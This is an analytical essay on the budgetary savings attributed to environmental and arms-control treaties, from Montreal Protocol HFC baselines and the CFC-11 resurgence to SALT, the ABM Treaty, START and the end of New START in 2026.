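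Baselines create a similar incentive. For most developing countries, the HFC baseline is average use or production in 2020–2022 plus 65% of the older HCFC baseline. China's HFC production rose from 1.21 Gt CO2e in 2020 to 1.58 Gt in 2022, then fell to 1.47 Gt in 2023, when extra production no longer raised the baseline. This pattern is consistent with producers inflating the baseline, though the pandemic may also have held down production in 2020.

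With the HCFC allowance, China's baseline came to 1.85 Gt. The 10% cut due in 2029 will leave a limit of 1.67 Gt, which is more than China produced in any year from 2020 to 2024. So TEAP expects China and India to need no money for production cuts in 2027–2029, apart from $2 million to prepare plans. The high baseline has weakened the early limits, but it hasn't yet led to payments to Chinese producers for cutting production.

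### Two ways to pay for destroying HFC-23

The risk of overpaying is greatest with HFC-23, a waste gas from making HCFC-22. The Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism let rich countries buy credits for emission cuts in developing countries. HCFC-22 factories earned one credit for each tonne of CO2 equivalent they avoided by burning HFC-23, and sold the credits at the market price even if burning the gas cost very little.

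The mechanism counted a kilogram of HFC-23 as 11.7 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, so destroying one kilogram earned €117 at €10 per credit. In 2007 the legal scholar Michael Wara estimated in *Nature* that buyers would pay about €4.7 billion for these credits, while destroying the gas would cost less than €100 million. Some producers could earn more from destroying the waste than from selling the refrigerant. This gave them a reason to make more HCFC-22, which also damages ozone, or to run their plants in ways that produced more waste. The mechanism's rules limited both, but a later study by Lambert Schneider found two plants that produced less HFC-23 in periods when they couldn't claim credits for it. The European Union stopped accepting the credits in its carbon market in 2013.

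The Multilateral Fund bases its payments on cost. It agreed to pay $6.28 per kilogram for factories in Argentina (about 42 cents per tonne of CO2 equivalent) and $4.19 per kilogram for factories in Mexico (about 28 cents). TEAP's table lists about ten times as many kilograms for Mexico as this price implies, which is probably an error. The Fund covers running costs only after verification of how much gas the factory destroyed, and it caps the total. Mexico's reported emissions fell from 128.5 tonnes in 2021 to less than a kilogram in 2024, and Argentina's fell from 33.3 tonnes to zero.

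The Kigali Amendment already requires countries to destroy HFC-23 as far as practicable, so the grants may have paid for destruction that these governments would have enforced anyway. The need for funding is even less clear in India, which has reported no HFC-23 emissions since 2021. The Fund's business plan still includes $8 million for a project to control them there.

### The return of CFC-11

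China closed its last large CFC plants in 2007, two and a half years ahead of the treaty deadline, under an agreement worth about $150 million from the Fund. Across several countries, closing CFC production cost an average of $3.45 per kilogram of annual output. By 2010 countries were reporting almost no production of CFC-11, a gas once widely used to make insulating foam.

The atmosphere still contained a lot of CFC-11 from earlier decades, and old foam kept leaking more. Scientists expected the concentration to decline at a steady or increasing rate. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%. Faster leakage from old foam couldn't easily explain such a sudden increase. The difference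 in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also widened, and measurements of air reaching Hawaii suggested a source in eastern Asia.

That summer the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted Chinese foam companies. Eighteen, in ten provinces, admitted using CFC-11, mainly because it was cheaper than the legal alternative, HCFC-141b. The Protocol's limits on HCFCs had begun in 2013 and may have made the illegal chemical more attractive.

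Matthew Rigby and colleagues located much of the source in 2019, using monitoring stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma. The stations recorded spikes of CFC-11 when the wind blew from eastern China. Combining these measurements with models of air movement, they found that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This accounted for at least 40–60% of the global increase. They couldn't say where the rest came from, because few stations elsewhere could detect such emissions.

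Chinese authorities inspected foam factories, shut down illegal producers and prosecuted some of those responsible. The parties adopted decisions on the emissions in 2018 and 2019, and the 2019 decision also dealt with enforcement more generally. Two papers in *Nature* in 2021 reported that global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes a year between 2018 and 2019, and that emissions from eastern China had returned to roughly their earlier level.

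The episode barely changes the Fund's average cost per tonne. Subtracting 13,000 tonnes from the consumption the Fund has eliminated would raise that cost by less than 5%. Actual production must have been larger than 13,000 tonnes, since foam holds most of its CFC-11 for years, but even production several times that amount would leave most of the earlier phase-out intact.

The Fund compensated known producers for closing their plants, and as far as anyone can tell those plants stayed closed. But the payments didn't stop new producers from profiting by making CFC-11 in small workshops. The Fund's auditors were unlikely to find these workshops because they checked official figures and registered factories. Scientists detected the new production by measuring the air, about five years after it began.

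TEAP estimates that pilot projects to monitor the air in poorly covered regions would cost $10–15 million between 2027 and 2035, compared with more than $2 billion for developing countries' HFC reductions. Experts had picked ten possible locations by 2025, and the committee decided in June 2026 to go ahead with pilot projects, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026). In November, however, the parties failed to agree on how host countries would operate the stations. Illegal production in much of the global South could still continue for years before anyone traced it.

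## Savings claimed for SALT and the ABM Treaty

Claims that the early nuclear treaties saved money are based on comparing US weapons spending with the cost of a larger programme that the United States never carried out. For the ABM Treaty, that programme was a real plan with a known price, but for SALT it was mostly a guess about what the United States would have bought if the Soviet Union had built more.

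### The missile defence that Congress closed

In March 1969, President Nixon proposed Safeguard, a system of interceptor missiles to protect bases for bombers and intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). It replaced a more ambitious plan to protect cities. According to Schwartz (1997), in *Missile Defense*, the government expected to spend $10.3 billion on Safeguard, including operating costs, or $43.2 billion in 1996 dollars. It actually spent $21.3 billion in 1996 dollars, according to the Brookings Institution, which studied the cost of American nuclear weapons. (Schwartz, who edited that study, gives $21.5 billion.) Spending was therefore about $22 billion less than planned.

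The treaty must account for some of this gap, because its limit of two sites, reduced to one in 1974, ruled out most of the plan. The remaining site, at Nekoma in North Dakota, became fully operational on 1 October 1975, and less than four months later Congress ordered its immediate closure. The House Appropriations Committee pointed out that a single site, which was all the treaty then allowed, could do little. But it also cited new Soviet missiles with several independently targeted warheads (MIRVs), which would have strained a larger system too.

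Safeguard also had weak support before the treaty. In August 1969 the Senate approved the first phase only because Vice President Agnew broke a tie. Before the Nekoma site was fully working, the Army had decided that it would close in July 1976. It seems most likely that Congress would have stopped building once the Soviet MIRVs appeared, around 1975. If so, the treaty saved only what the United States would have spent on other sites in the three years or so before that, which is a fairly small share of the $22 billion.

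The treaty may have saved money on other weapons, however. In *Taunting Pandora* (1984), the Federation of American Scientists, a group that lobbied for arms control, argued that President Reagan's plans for missile defence gave the Soviet Union every incentive to build more offensive missiles. If so, a ban on missile defences also held down spending on offensive missiles, a saving not included in Safeguard's accounts.

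### Spending before and after the 2002 withdrawal

A second way to estimate how much the ABM Treaty held down spending is to compare missile defence spending before and after the American withdrawal in June 2002. Schwartz counted $51 billion, in 1996 dollars, between the launch of Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative in 1983 and the beginning of 1997. That is roughly $3.6 billion a year, or $5.6 billion at 2020 prices. *Did abandoning the ABM Treaty make America safer?* (Farabaugh and Holmes 2019), written for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which campaigns for such treaties, cites a government estimate of $142 billion for the 17 years after the withdrawal. That is about $8.4 billion a year, an increase of about half.

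If the treaty had held spending down by the same $2.8 billion in each of its 30 years, it would have saved about $84 billion at 2020 prices, compared with about $34 billion for the Safeguard gap. But the larger figure includes the effect of new threats as if it were a saving from the treaty. President Bush withdrew shortly after the attacks of September 2001, when officials were worried about missiles from North Korea, Iran and Iraq. Few of those officials would have wanted to pay for a defence against those countries in 1980.

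The treaty also did not stop the United States from spending heavily on missile defence. Von Hippel (2021), in *US Expenditures on Ballistic Missile Defense Through Fiscal Year 2021*, put total spending since the early 1960s at $377 billion in 2020 dollars. His yearly figures rise sharply in the mid-1980s, when the treaty still applied, and again in the early 2000s. He attributes the later rise to the US withdrawal from the treaty and to Bush's order to begin deploying a ground-based defence by the end of 2004.

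Money not spent on a defence is a net gain only if the defence would have been worth less than it would have cost. Experience since 2002 favours the treaty on this point. The ground-based system received $67 billion of the $142 billion, and according to Farabaugh and Holmes it has succeeded in fewer than 55% of its tests, which were highly scripted.

### Brown's $30 billion

The best-known claim about SALT II's savings comes from Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, who told a New York audience in April 1979, two months before the signing, that the treaty would save $30 billion over ten years. The figure was the difference between what it would cost to maintain "essential equivalence" with Soviet forces under the treaty and without one, according to Time's *Starting the campaign for a new U.S.-Soviet arms pact*. Brown also said that without the treaty the Soviet Union could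 have nearly one-third more long-range missiles and bombers and put up to 40 warheads on each of its largest missiles, according to *Pact will save cash* (The Press, 1979).

Brown was starting a campaign to win the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, so he had reason to choose a no-treaty scenario that made the savings look large. But his claim of $30 billion was not extravagant, since $3 billion a year was about 2.4% of the defence spending that Carter proposed for 1980.

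Almost none of the saving could come from cuts to American weapons, because the treaty's ceiling was 2,250 missile launchers and bombers and the Pentagon had about 2,240. The Joint Chiefs of Staff later testified that the effect on American programmes was "nominal". Work on a new submarine missile, a mobile land-based missile and cruise missiles could go ahead, and Brown said the country would need larger strategic programmes even with the treaty. The $30 billion therefore depended on guesses that the Soviet Union would have built more without the treaty and that the United States would have paid to keep up.

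### The Pentagon's plan for failed talks

President Ford had already asked his defence secretary, James Schlesinger, for a supplementary budget showing what the Pentagon would buy if the SALT II talks failed. An undated memorandum from Henry Kissinger to Ford, *Contingency Budgets and SALT II*, records the response. It refers to the outline agreement that Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had reached at Vladivostok in November 1974.

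Schlesinger first suggested an extra $5.8 billion for one of the years in question. The formal proposal was for $2.4 billion, because the Pentagon had dropped most of a plan to speed up the B-1 bomber, along with purchases of cruise missiles and the MX, a large new ICBM. The only increase in the number of weapons was 100 Minuteman III missiles. Much of the rest of the money was for conventional forces, command systems and intelligence. Kissinger thought that if improvements in these areas mattered, the country should make them with or without a treaty. He told Ford that virtually everything on the list would be just as possible under SALT II.

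A sum of $2.4 billion a year for ten years comes to $24 billion, close to Brown's later figure, and $5.8 billion a year comes to $58 billion. But if the United States could have bought the same things under the treaty, the failure of the talks did not make them necessary, and success would have saved almost nothing. Ford's budget office came to much the same view. It recommended no net increase for 1976 and 1977, with any extra money for submarines and bombers to come from cuts elsewhere.

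Kissinger offered Ford three explanations: the Pentagon might have exaggerated its fears about a bad agreement, its existing plans might be enough in any circumstances, or the proposal might badly understate what the country would need. Only the third would allow a large saving. Kissinger was not a neutral judge, since he had helped negotiate the agreement and was glad to catch its critics in a contradiction. He also expected the Soviet Union to do more without a treaty, at a minimum keeping about 2,600 missiles and bombers instead of cutting them to the agreed 2,400.

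### Shelters for the MX

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyses spending for Congress, made a more detailed estimate of what Soviet restraint was worth. American officials expected that by the early to middle 1980s the Soviet Union would be able to destroy more than 90% of US land-based missiles in a surprise attack. One remedy was to build thousands of underground shelters and secretly move a few hundred MX missiles among them, so that an attacker would have to hit every shelter to be sure of destroying the missiles. The more warheads the Soviet Union had, the more shelters and missiles the United States would need.

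*The MX Missile and Multiple Protective Structure Basing* (Soule and Davison, 1979) calculates what it would cost to have 1,000 warheads left after an attack. The costs are in 1980 dollars and include 12.5 years of operation.

| Soviet land-based missiles around 1990 | Soviet warheads | Cost to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Limits lower than in SALT II | 3,900 | $27bn |
| SALT II limits, no effort to add warheads | 5,928 | $35bn |
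| SALT II limits, as many warheads as allowed | 8,200 | $41bn |
| No limits, more missiles | 9,100 | $45bn |
| No limits, more warheads on each missile | 15,000 | $48bn |
| No limits, more of both | 23,000 | $63bn |

The saving from the limits depends on which two rows are compared. It is only $4 billion if the Soviet Union would have built up to the limits under the treaty and slightly beyond them without it, but $28 billion if it would have shown restraint under the treaty and none without it. A single weapons system could in principle account for nearly all of Brown's $30 billion.

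There were good reasons to doubt such a saving even in 1979. SALT II would expire at the end of 1985 and the shelters would not be complete until about 1990, so the saving depended on the limits outlasting the treaty. The ABM Treaty could also raise the cost. Soule and Davison noted that against a very large Soviet force, interceptors might protect the missiles more cheaply than additional shelters, but the ABM Treaty prohibited the mobile defences this would require. The saving was zero because Reagan abandoned the shelters in 1981, before any were built, and the Air Force put 50 MX missiles in existing silos.

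### The projection of 21,000 warheads

In May 1986 Reagan decided that the United States would stop observing the unratified SALT II limits, and the House Armed Services Committee asked the CBO what this might cost. A year earlier, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had told Congress that without limits the Soviet Union could deploy between 16,000 and 21,000 strategic warheads by the mid-1990s, up from about 10,000. In *Forgoing SALT*, Dombey (1986) used the top of that range.

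In this scenario the Soviet Union would have about 6,900 more warheads than the United States by 1996. Dombey calculated the cost of several ways to close the gap, at 1987 prices.

| Additional American forces | Cost to buy |
|---|---|
| 867 MX missiles in existing silos | $27bn |
| 680 MX missiles in new silos | $85bn |
| 680 MX missiles in new, extra-hard silos | $100bn |
| 36 Trident submarines with their missiles | $94bn |

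A fourth possibility was 270 bombers with 28 weapons each. At the manufacturer's price for the B-1B, $10.8 billion for 48, these would cost about $61 billion. The Trident submarines would also need three or four new bases at about $2 billion each, and would cost $2.5 billion a year to run. They were not a practical option by the mid-1990s because the country had only one shipyard that built them, and it built one a year.

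These costs overstate what the limits were worth. The limits applied mainly to launchers, and Dombey expected both sides to keep adding warheads even if they observed the limits. By 1996 the United States would have about 13,700 warheads and the Soviet Union about 15,300. Americans were apparently prepared to accept this gap of 1,600 under SALT, so the limits saved them only the cost of the other 5,300 warheads. This reduces the estimate for submarines from $94 billion to about $72 billion, and for missiles in existing silos from $27 billion to about $21 billion.

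The United States could also have responded far more cheaply for several years. By keeping old Poseidon submarines in service and fitting more B-52 bombers with cruise missiles, it could have added about 2,000 warheads by 1990 for $1.1 billion. It would then have had 13,600 warheads, compared with 14,300 for the Soviet Union.

The United States could also have chosen not to respond to the Soviet buildup. Dombey estimated that even after the full buildup, about 9,800 American warheads would survive an attack that came with some warning, compared with 9,300 under SALT. The number is higher without the limits because the United States could keep more of its older submarines and bombers. Whether it needed to match the Soviet total depended on whether one thought equal numbers helped to deter war.

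Dombey presented the 21,000 warheads as an upper bound and said they were no more likely than no change in Soviet plans. The CIA had told Congress that, without limits, the Soviet Union would not necessarily go beyond 12,000 to 13,000 warheads, which is fewer than the 15,300 Dombey projected with limits. The two estimates count warheads slightly differently, but the disagreement between forecasters was evidently about as large as the effect they were trying to measure.

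### What happened without the limits

The United States exceeded the SALT II ceiling on multiple-warhead launchers in November 1986 by putting cruise missiles on one more B-52 than the treaty allowed. No Soviet surge followed, and by 1996 the Soviet Union no longer existed. In data exchanged for START in September 1990, the Soviet Union declared 10,271 warheads, compared with 14,300 for that year in Dombey's high scenario. The START rules undercount weapons on bombers, but the Soviet Union had relatively few of these. It declared 744 land-based missiles with multiple warheads, fewer than the 820 that SALT II would have allowed. Its largest missile, which Brown had said could carry up to 40 warheads, still carried ten.

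The Reagan administration had predicted this fairly well. In a *Letter to Congressional Leaders* (1986), Reagan wrote that the Soviet Union would not necessarily expand its forces much beyond its existing plans, because those forces were already more than large enough for any reasonable military purpose. On this evidence, the limits were saving the United States very little by 1986.

The SALT limits may still have saved money earlier. In 1983 the Soviet Union had 818 multiple-warhead ICBMs, two below the limit, after a rapid buildup. Soule and Davison had expected it to pass 820 by 1982 if nothing prevented it. The Federation of American Scientists also counted hundreds of older missiles and ten submarines that the Soviet military had dismantled to make room for new ones under the two SALT agreements. Some of these were obsolete and would have gone anyway, but the limit probably influenced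 the decision to stop at 818 ICBMs. After 1986 the Soviet economy was in trouble, Mikhail Gorbachev wanted deep cuts, and the START talks offered a way to get them, so Soviet restraint in those years is weak evidence of what an earlier Soviet government would have done.

Critics on both sides of the debate complained that the arsenals grew under the treaties. Dombey estimated that each superpower had added about 2,000 warheads since 1982 while broadly observing the SALT II limits. Reagan wrote that SALT had "codified" a major buildup, in which the number of Soviet strategic weapons had quadrupled since 1972. On the other side of the debate, the Federation of American Scientists had made a similar complaint in *SALT II Agreement Being Denuded of Arms Control Benefits* (1979), which printed Senate testimony by its director, Jeremy Stone. He expected the Soviet Union to go from 5,000 warheads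 to as many as 10,000 under the treaty. By 1986 the Soviet Union had about 10,100.

The treaty could still have had an effect. If the Soviet Union would otherwise have reached 12,000 warheads by 1986, the limits prevented 1,900, even though the total doubled. Stone said that the treaty helped, at best, only in that things would otherwise have been worse.

### Arms spending as the price of ratification

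A treaty can also cost money if a government has to buy weapons to get it approved. Carter decided to develop the MX shortly before he signed SALT II in June 1979, and *FAS Terms MX the ABM of the 1980's* (Federation of American Scientists, 1979) describes this decision as a concession made to get the treaty ratified. If that is right, the $35 billion or more for the missiles and their shelters should be counted as a cost of the treaty, and it cancels out the $30 billion saving Brown claimed.

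The defence spending demanded in return for ratifying the treaty rose during the Senate hearings that summer. Kissinger, by then out of office, testified that he would support the treaty only if Congress and the president first agreed on a larger military programme. He cited the Joint Chiefs' request for defence spending to grow by 5% a year after inflation, when the administration had promised 3%. A senior Carter aide said that the White House would "work out the dollars" if that would secure the treaty, according to Time's *Kissinger’s testimony helps concentrate an emerging consensus*.

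*Time* put the cost of the 5% increase requested by the Joint Chiefs at more than $6 billion for 1980. Carter had already accepted three of the five percentage points, and the other two were worth about $2.4 billion. If Congress had added that amount every year for ten years, it would have spent $24 billion, or four-fifths of what Brown said the treaty would save. If spending had instead grown at 5% a year for a decade, it would have cost about $167 billion more than growth at 3%.

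Stone blamed the ratification procedure. One-third of the Senate can block a treaty, so a few undecided senators can demand a great deal for their votes. He noted that some hawks and some doves had begun to suspect that ratifying SALT II might lead to more weapons than defeating it.

The record is fairly clear that most of this spending was not an incremental cost of the treaty, because the senators who demanded it in return for supporting SALT II, and the next president, wanted to spend the money anyway. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote, and the treaty never came up again. American defence spending still doubled between 1980 and 1986, while prices rose by about a third. Spending grew faster than the Joint Chiefs had asked for, even though the Senate had not ratified the treaty.

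## Savings from the INF Treaty, START and New START

The INF Treaty and START made both sides give up weapons they already had, whereas SALT mostly capped forces that were still growing. This should make the savings from the later treaties easier to identify, but the estimates still depend on which American spending plan an analyst treats as the no-treaty scenario. The CBO's work on START shows how much that choice affects the result.

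### The INF Treaty

By mid-1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed about 1,850 missiles under the INF Treaty and the United States about 850. Many of the American missiles were nearly new and the Pentagon had already paid for most of them, so the treaty could save little more than the cost of operating them.

O'Hanlon, Bryton and Hall (1993) estimated in *Implementing START II*, a CBO paper, that the INF Treaty, START and the cuts in short-range weapons that Presidents Bush and Gorbachev announced in 1991 would together reduce American nuclear spending by some $14 billion a year, in 1993 dollars, from the $57 billion or more anticipated in the Pentagon's 1990 plan. But practically none of that saving can come from the INF Treaty, which took effect in June 1988, because the 1990 plan already left out the missiles it banned.

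The INF inspections cost little compared with nuclear forces. Each side could visit the other's missile bases and keep inspectors permanently outside one missile plant. According to figures that Reischauer (1991), then the CBO's director, gave the Senate, all arms control monitoring and compliance under existing plans, including the INF inspections, would cost about $200 million a year in 1992 dollars, or 0.4% of spending on nuclear forces.

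The treaty may also have imposed costs that these budgets don't show. It banned missiles with conventional warheads too, so for three decades the United States had to use ships and aircraft for strikes at those ranges. After it withdrew in 2019, the Pentagon began work on ground-launched replacements. The Congressional Budget Office's *The Potential Costs of Expanding U.S. Strategic Nuclear Forces* (2020) mentions at least one such programme but gives no price, because development had barely started. If the new missiles can do the same job for less money, the ban added to U.S. military costs.

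### Three baselines for START

In February 1990, while negotiators were still working on START, the Congressional Budget Office's *Budgetary and Military Effects of the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START) Treaty* compared three ways the United States could meet the expected limits. The savings are in 1990 dollars for a typical year after all the changes, measured against U.S. spending on similar weapons in 1990.

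| Approach | Planned forces | Warheads available | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum modernisation | 132 B-2 bombers, 23 Trident submarines, 500 small ICBMs, 50 MX missiles on trains | 8,900 | $3bn |
| Cheaper mix | 66 B-2s, 20 Tridents, 250 small ICBMs, 50 MX missiles on trains | 8,600 | $8bn |
| Minimum modernisation | 15 B-2s and 17 Tridents, all already bought; old missiles kept | 8,600 | $12bn |

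The United States had about 11,800 available warheads at the time, so all three approaches cut the total by roughly a quarter. The often-quoted cut of 50% used START's counting rules, under which a bomber full of bombs counted as one warhead. Because the treaty is the same in every row, the $9 billion difference between the top and bottom rows comes from decisions about bombers, submarines and missiles that the treaty left to each government. A country that wanted to spend less could have chosen the bottom row without any treaty, although it might have been less willing to.

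The three approaches also differ in when savings would begin. Minimum modernisation could save money at once because the government would cancel expensive purchases, while maximum modernisation could raise spending for several years before old weapons were retired and operating costs fell. None of the figures includes the cost of verification, which the CBO could not yet estimate with confidence.

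Nineteen months later, Reischauer gave the Senate Foreign Relations Committee two estimates, both averaged over 15 years in 1992 dollars. START would save at most a few hundred million dollars a year compared with the administration's plan at the time, and monitoring costs might cancel out those savings. Complying with START would save nearly $7 billion a year compared with the plan of January 1990. Prices rose by less than 10 percent between 1990 and 1992, so inflation explains very little of the differences among these estimates.

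| Baseline | Saving per year | Dollars of |
|---|---|---|
| Actual spending in 1990 | $3bn to $12bn | 1990 |
| Administration's plan in September 1991 | A few hundred million at most, possibly nothing | 1992 |
| Administration's plan in January 1990 | Nearly $7bn | 1992 |

The comparison with 1990 spending is useful to a budget committee that wants to know how far spending will fall from its current level. It uses money the government actually spent and doesn't require guessing what the Pentagon would have done without the treaty. But a before-and-after comparison doesn't estimate the treaty's effect, because the heavy spending on new weapons in 1990 would have ended at some point anyway.

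A senator voting on ratification in 1991 needed to compare START with the cuts the administration already planned. By then it intended to go from 12,900 strategic warheads to 11,500, and START would require the removal of only about 1,000 more. If the Senate had rejected the treaty and the Pentagon had kept to its plan, the country would have lost only the savings from removing those last 1,000.

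Reischauer's tables allow a rough check on how small those savings were. One option he priced kept American warheads at the START level and banned the heaviest land-based missiles, which only the Soviet Union had. Excluding missile defence, it saved $0.4 billion a year on weapons and added $0.3 billion a year in monitoring and compliance costs. The net saving was $0.1 billion a year, or about $1.5 billion over the 15 years. That total would be over $100 billion if measured against the January 1990 plan.

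The third comparison makes sense if the negotiations allowed the earlier cuts. The January 1990 plan included 132 B-2 bombers, at least 23 Trident submarines and the transfer of 50 MX missiles from silos to trains. By September 1991 the plan was for 75 bombers and 18 submarines, and the MX missiles were to stay in their silos. A government that expects a treaty has good reason to stop ordering weapons it will soon have to retire. An evaluator who uses the plan in force at signature as the baseline will miss these savings.

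Reischauer qualified this figure, saying that progress in the negotiations "may have" made the reductions possible and that some of them could have come from pressure on the budget. There was also plenty of other pressure to make cuts. The communist governments of eastern Europe had fallen in late 1989. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney cut the planned B-2 fleet to 75 in April 1990, fifteen months before START was signed, when many in Congress already objected to the bomber's price.

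Most of the $7 billion probably did not depend on START, and the best evidence is the round of cuts that followed. In January 1992, a month after the Soviet Union dissolved, the administration ended B-2 production and cancelled the small ICBM and two short-range missiles. According to O'Hanlon and colleagues, this saved roughly another $7 billion a year. No treaty required these cuts. If the government could make them because the threat had shrunk and money was short, it could probably have made most of the earlier ones for the same reasons. START itself therefore seems likely to have saved the United States well under $7 billion a year, though probably more than the net $0.1 billion, since it would be odd if nine years of negotiations had not influenced what the Pentagon ordered.

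A fourth possible answer includes the savings from dropping the administration's planned defences against strategic missiles, which would have been over $5 billion a year in 1992 dollars. START did not limit these defences, but the Soviet Union reserved the right to exceed START's limits if the United States abandoned the ABM Treaty. Reischauer thought it would be difficult to say how much of this saving to attribute to START. An analyst who had already credited it to the ABM Treaty would count it twice by also crediting it to START.

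### Why savings lag behind warhead cuts

Reischauer also priced much deeper cuts, again in 1992 dollars and averaged over 15 years. The administration's plan cost $49.6 billion a year.

| Limit on strategic warheads | Missiles and bombers | Saving per year | Share of the total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (current plan, about 11,500) | 1,749 | – | – |
| 6,000 | 898 | $9.3bn | 19% |
| 3,000 | 863 | $14.3bn | 29% |
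| 1,000 | 722 | $16.7bn | 34% |

The last option would have left the United States with over 90% fewer strategic warheads than in early 1991 and no short-range nuclear weapons, but the country would still have spent about two-thirds as much.

One reason is that governments spend mainly on delivery systems rather than warheads. In the 1,000-warhead option, the number of missiles and bombers falls by only 62% from the 1991 level, because each missile carries a single warhead. Single-warhead missiles make the force safer in a crisis, since an attacker has to use about as many warheads as it destroys. More of the missiles are also on submarines or mobile launchers, which are hard to hit but expensive to run.

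Other costs depend little on the size of the arsenal. The Energy Department's spending on warheads would fall by only $2.3 billion a year from $13.4 billion. Part of that budget paid for cleaning up polluted weapons sites, which the country had to do regardless. The military would still need secure communications with its forces. Monitoring and compliance would cost $0.9 billion a year more, because smaller arsenals require closer checks for hidden warheads and missiles.

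The savings would also be smaller if the country was never going to build the missile defences. Reischauer's $16.7 billion includes $4.3 billion from scaling back defences, most of which had been planned but not built. Without that $4.3 billion, the saving is $12.4 billion out of $44.3 billion, or 28%.

He also assumed that all cuts in purchases would take effect in 1992. If a new treaty took as long to negotiate as START had, the estimates would greatly overstate the savings in the early years. But he noted that if a treaty began to look likely, tight budgets might lead the government to make the cuts before it was signed. The savings would then be real, but an evaluator would again have trouble deciding whether the treaty had produced them.

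### START II

Presidents Bush and Yeltsin signed START II in January 1993. It would have limited each side to 3,500 deployed strategic warheads and banned land-based missiles with more than one warhead. O'Hanlon and colleagues estimated that all the changes in American nuclear plans since 1990 would save about $16 billion a year in 1993 dollars. They attributed about $7 billion to the budget of February 1991, another $7 billion to the budget of January 1992, and $2 billion to START II.

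Of that $2 billion, about $100 million a year came from no longer operating the MX missile and about $300 million from retiring 33 older B-52 bombers. The remaining $1.5 billion was based on the assumption that the Energy Department would reorganise its weapons plants and laboratories. START II placed no limits on those plants, on the design of new warheads, or on the number of warheads a country could keep in storage. The reorganisation was a plausible consequence of a smaller force, but the treaty did not require it.

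The paper then showed that, under the same treaty, keeping fewer bombers, land-based missiles and missile defences would save a further $4.4 billion a year. Scrapping all land-based missiles and dismantling surplus warheads would save $7.2 billion, even after $500 million a year in aid to help the former Soviet republics reduce their arsenals. In both cases, the United States could still deploy 3,500 warheads. As in 1990, the government could save more through its own choices than through the treaty's limits.

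START II never entered into force. The Congressional Budget Office later wrote that both sides had largely complied anyway, although Russia kept many of the multiple-warhead missiles the treaty would have banned. An analyst who credits START II with the American savings would need to explain how it produced them without being in force. It seems more likely that smaller arsenals suited both governments for a while and the treaty reflected that.

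### The price of losing New START

In August 2020, six months before New START was due to expire, the CBO published estimates of what its end might cost. As requested, it estimated the cost of expanding American forces to the warhead levels of three earlier treaties: 1,700–2,200 (the Moscow Treaty of 2002), 3,000–3,500 (START II) and 6,000 (START). The estimates are in 2020 dollars and cover only costs beyond existing plans.

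| Response to the end of New START | One-time cost | Extra cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to current plans (already within the Moscow Treaty range) | 0 | 0 |
| START II level, more warheads on existing missiles | $0.1bn | 0 |
| START II level, more missiles, submarines and bombers | $114–172bn | $3–8bn |
| START level, missiles heavily loaded, some new ones bought | $88–149bn | $4–10bn |
| START level, mostly by buying new missiles, submarines and bombers | $410–439bn | $24–28bn |

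The figures in the lower rows are much larger than the others because missiles and submarines cost far more than loading stored warheads onto them. For comparison, the Pentagon already planned to spend about $240 billion producing the next generation of missiles, submarines and bombers.

Even the highest figure excludes the cost of any new warheads the Energy Department would have to make, new bases and training facilities, and the intelligence that would have to replace inspections. A single missile-warning satellite cost about $1.1 billion, and 40 more missile interceptors in Alaska would cost about $5 billion.

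The counting rules have the opposite effect. The CBO used the Moscow Treaty's rules for every level because they come closest to the number of weapons actually deployed. By those rules, American forces in 2020 had 1,962 warheads, about 4,000 short of the START limit. START's own rules assigned each type of missile the largest number of warheads it had ever carried in tests. By those rules, the same forces had 3,920 warheads and were only about 2,100 short. The most expensive scenario is therefore a much bigger expansion than a return to the START limit under START's own rules would be.

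The study's estimates of what losing New START might cost included both zero and $439 billion, so supporters and opponents of extending the treaty could each accurately cite a figure that suited them. Frank Klotz, a retired general who had run the agency that makes American warheads, had already argued that the treaty's end would probably lead to a costly expansion and more spending on intelligence. Opponents mostly made arguments unrelated to money, saying that the treaty left out China, Russia's short-range weapons and some of its new long-range ones. Both sides cited the claim that Russia could load extra warheads faster than the United States, opponents as a flaw in the treaty and supporters as a reason to keep it.

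The CBO gave no probabilities, so its study doesn't yield an estimate of what the treaty was worth. Suppose an analyst in 2020 had thought there was a 90% chance of the country spending practically nothing extra, a 9% chance of it expanding its forces to the START II level, and a 1% chance of it expanding them to the START level. Using the middle of each cost range, the expected one-time cost is 0.09 × $143 billion + 0.01 × $425 billion, or about $17 billion. No one has good evidence about either of the two small probabilities, and doubling them doubles the result.

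There was a reasonable case for an estimate of zero savings. In an assessment shortly after New START took effect, the Pentagon concluded that no plausible Russian expansion would give Russia a militarily significant advantage, mainly because some American submarines are always hidden at sea. But ignoring a large Russian build-up would have broken with decades of American strategy, and the CBO thought a big enough numerical gap might lead the United States to respond for the sake of its allies even if it saw no military need.

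Discounting also matters more here than for most arms treaties. Additional missiles and submarines would probably not be available before the late 2030s, so most of the money would be spent decades after the treaty ended. If the $439 billion were spent an average of 20 years after the treaty ended, its present value would be $243 billion at a 3% discount rate and $113 billion at 7%.

The five-year extension of 2021 could at best postpone an expansion. At a 3% discount rate, delaying a cost by five years reduces its present value by about 14%. Even if the most expensive scenario had been certain, the extension would therefore have saved about $33 billion on purchases, far less than the headline number.

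### Forces and budgets since February 2026

When New START ended, the United States and Russia reportedly had a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while they talked (Lewis and Stein, 2026, *(Just Like) New START is Over*). The talks did not follow. As the six months ran out, Kommersant reported that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said that negotiations should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

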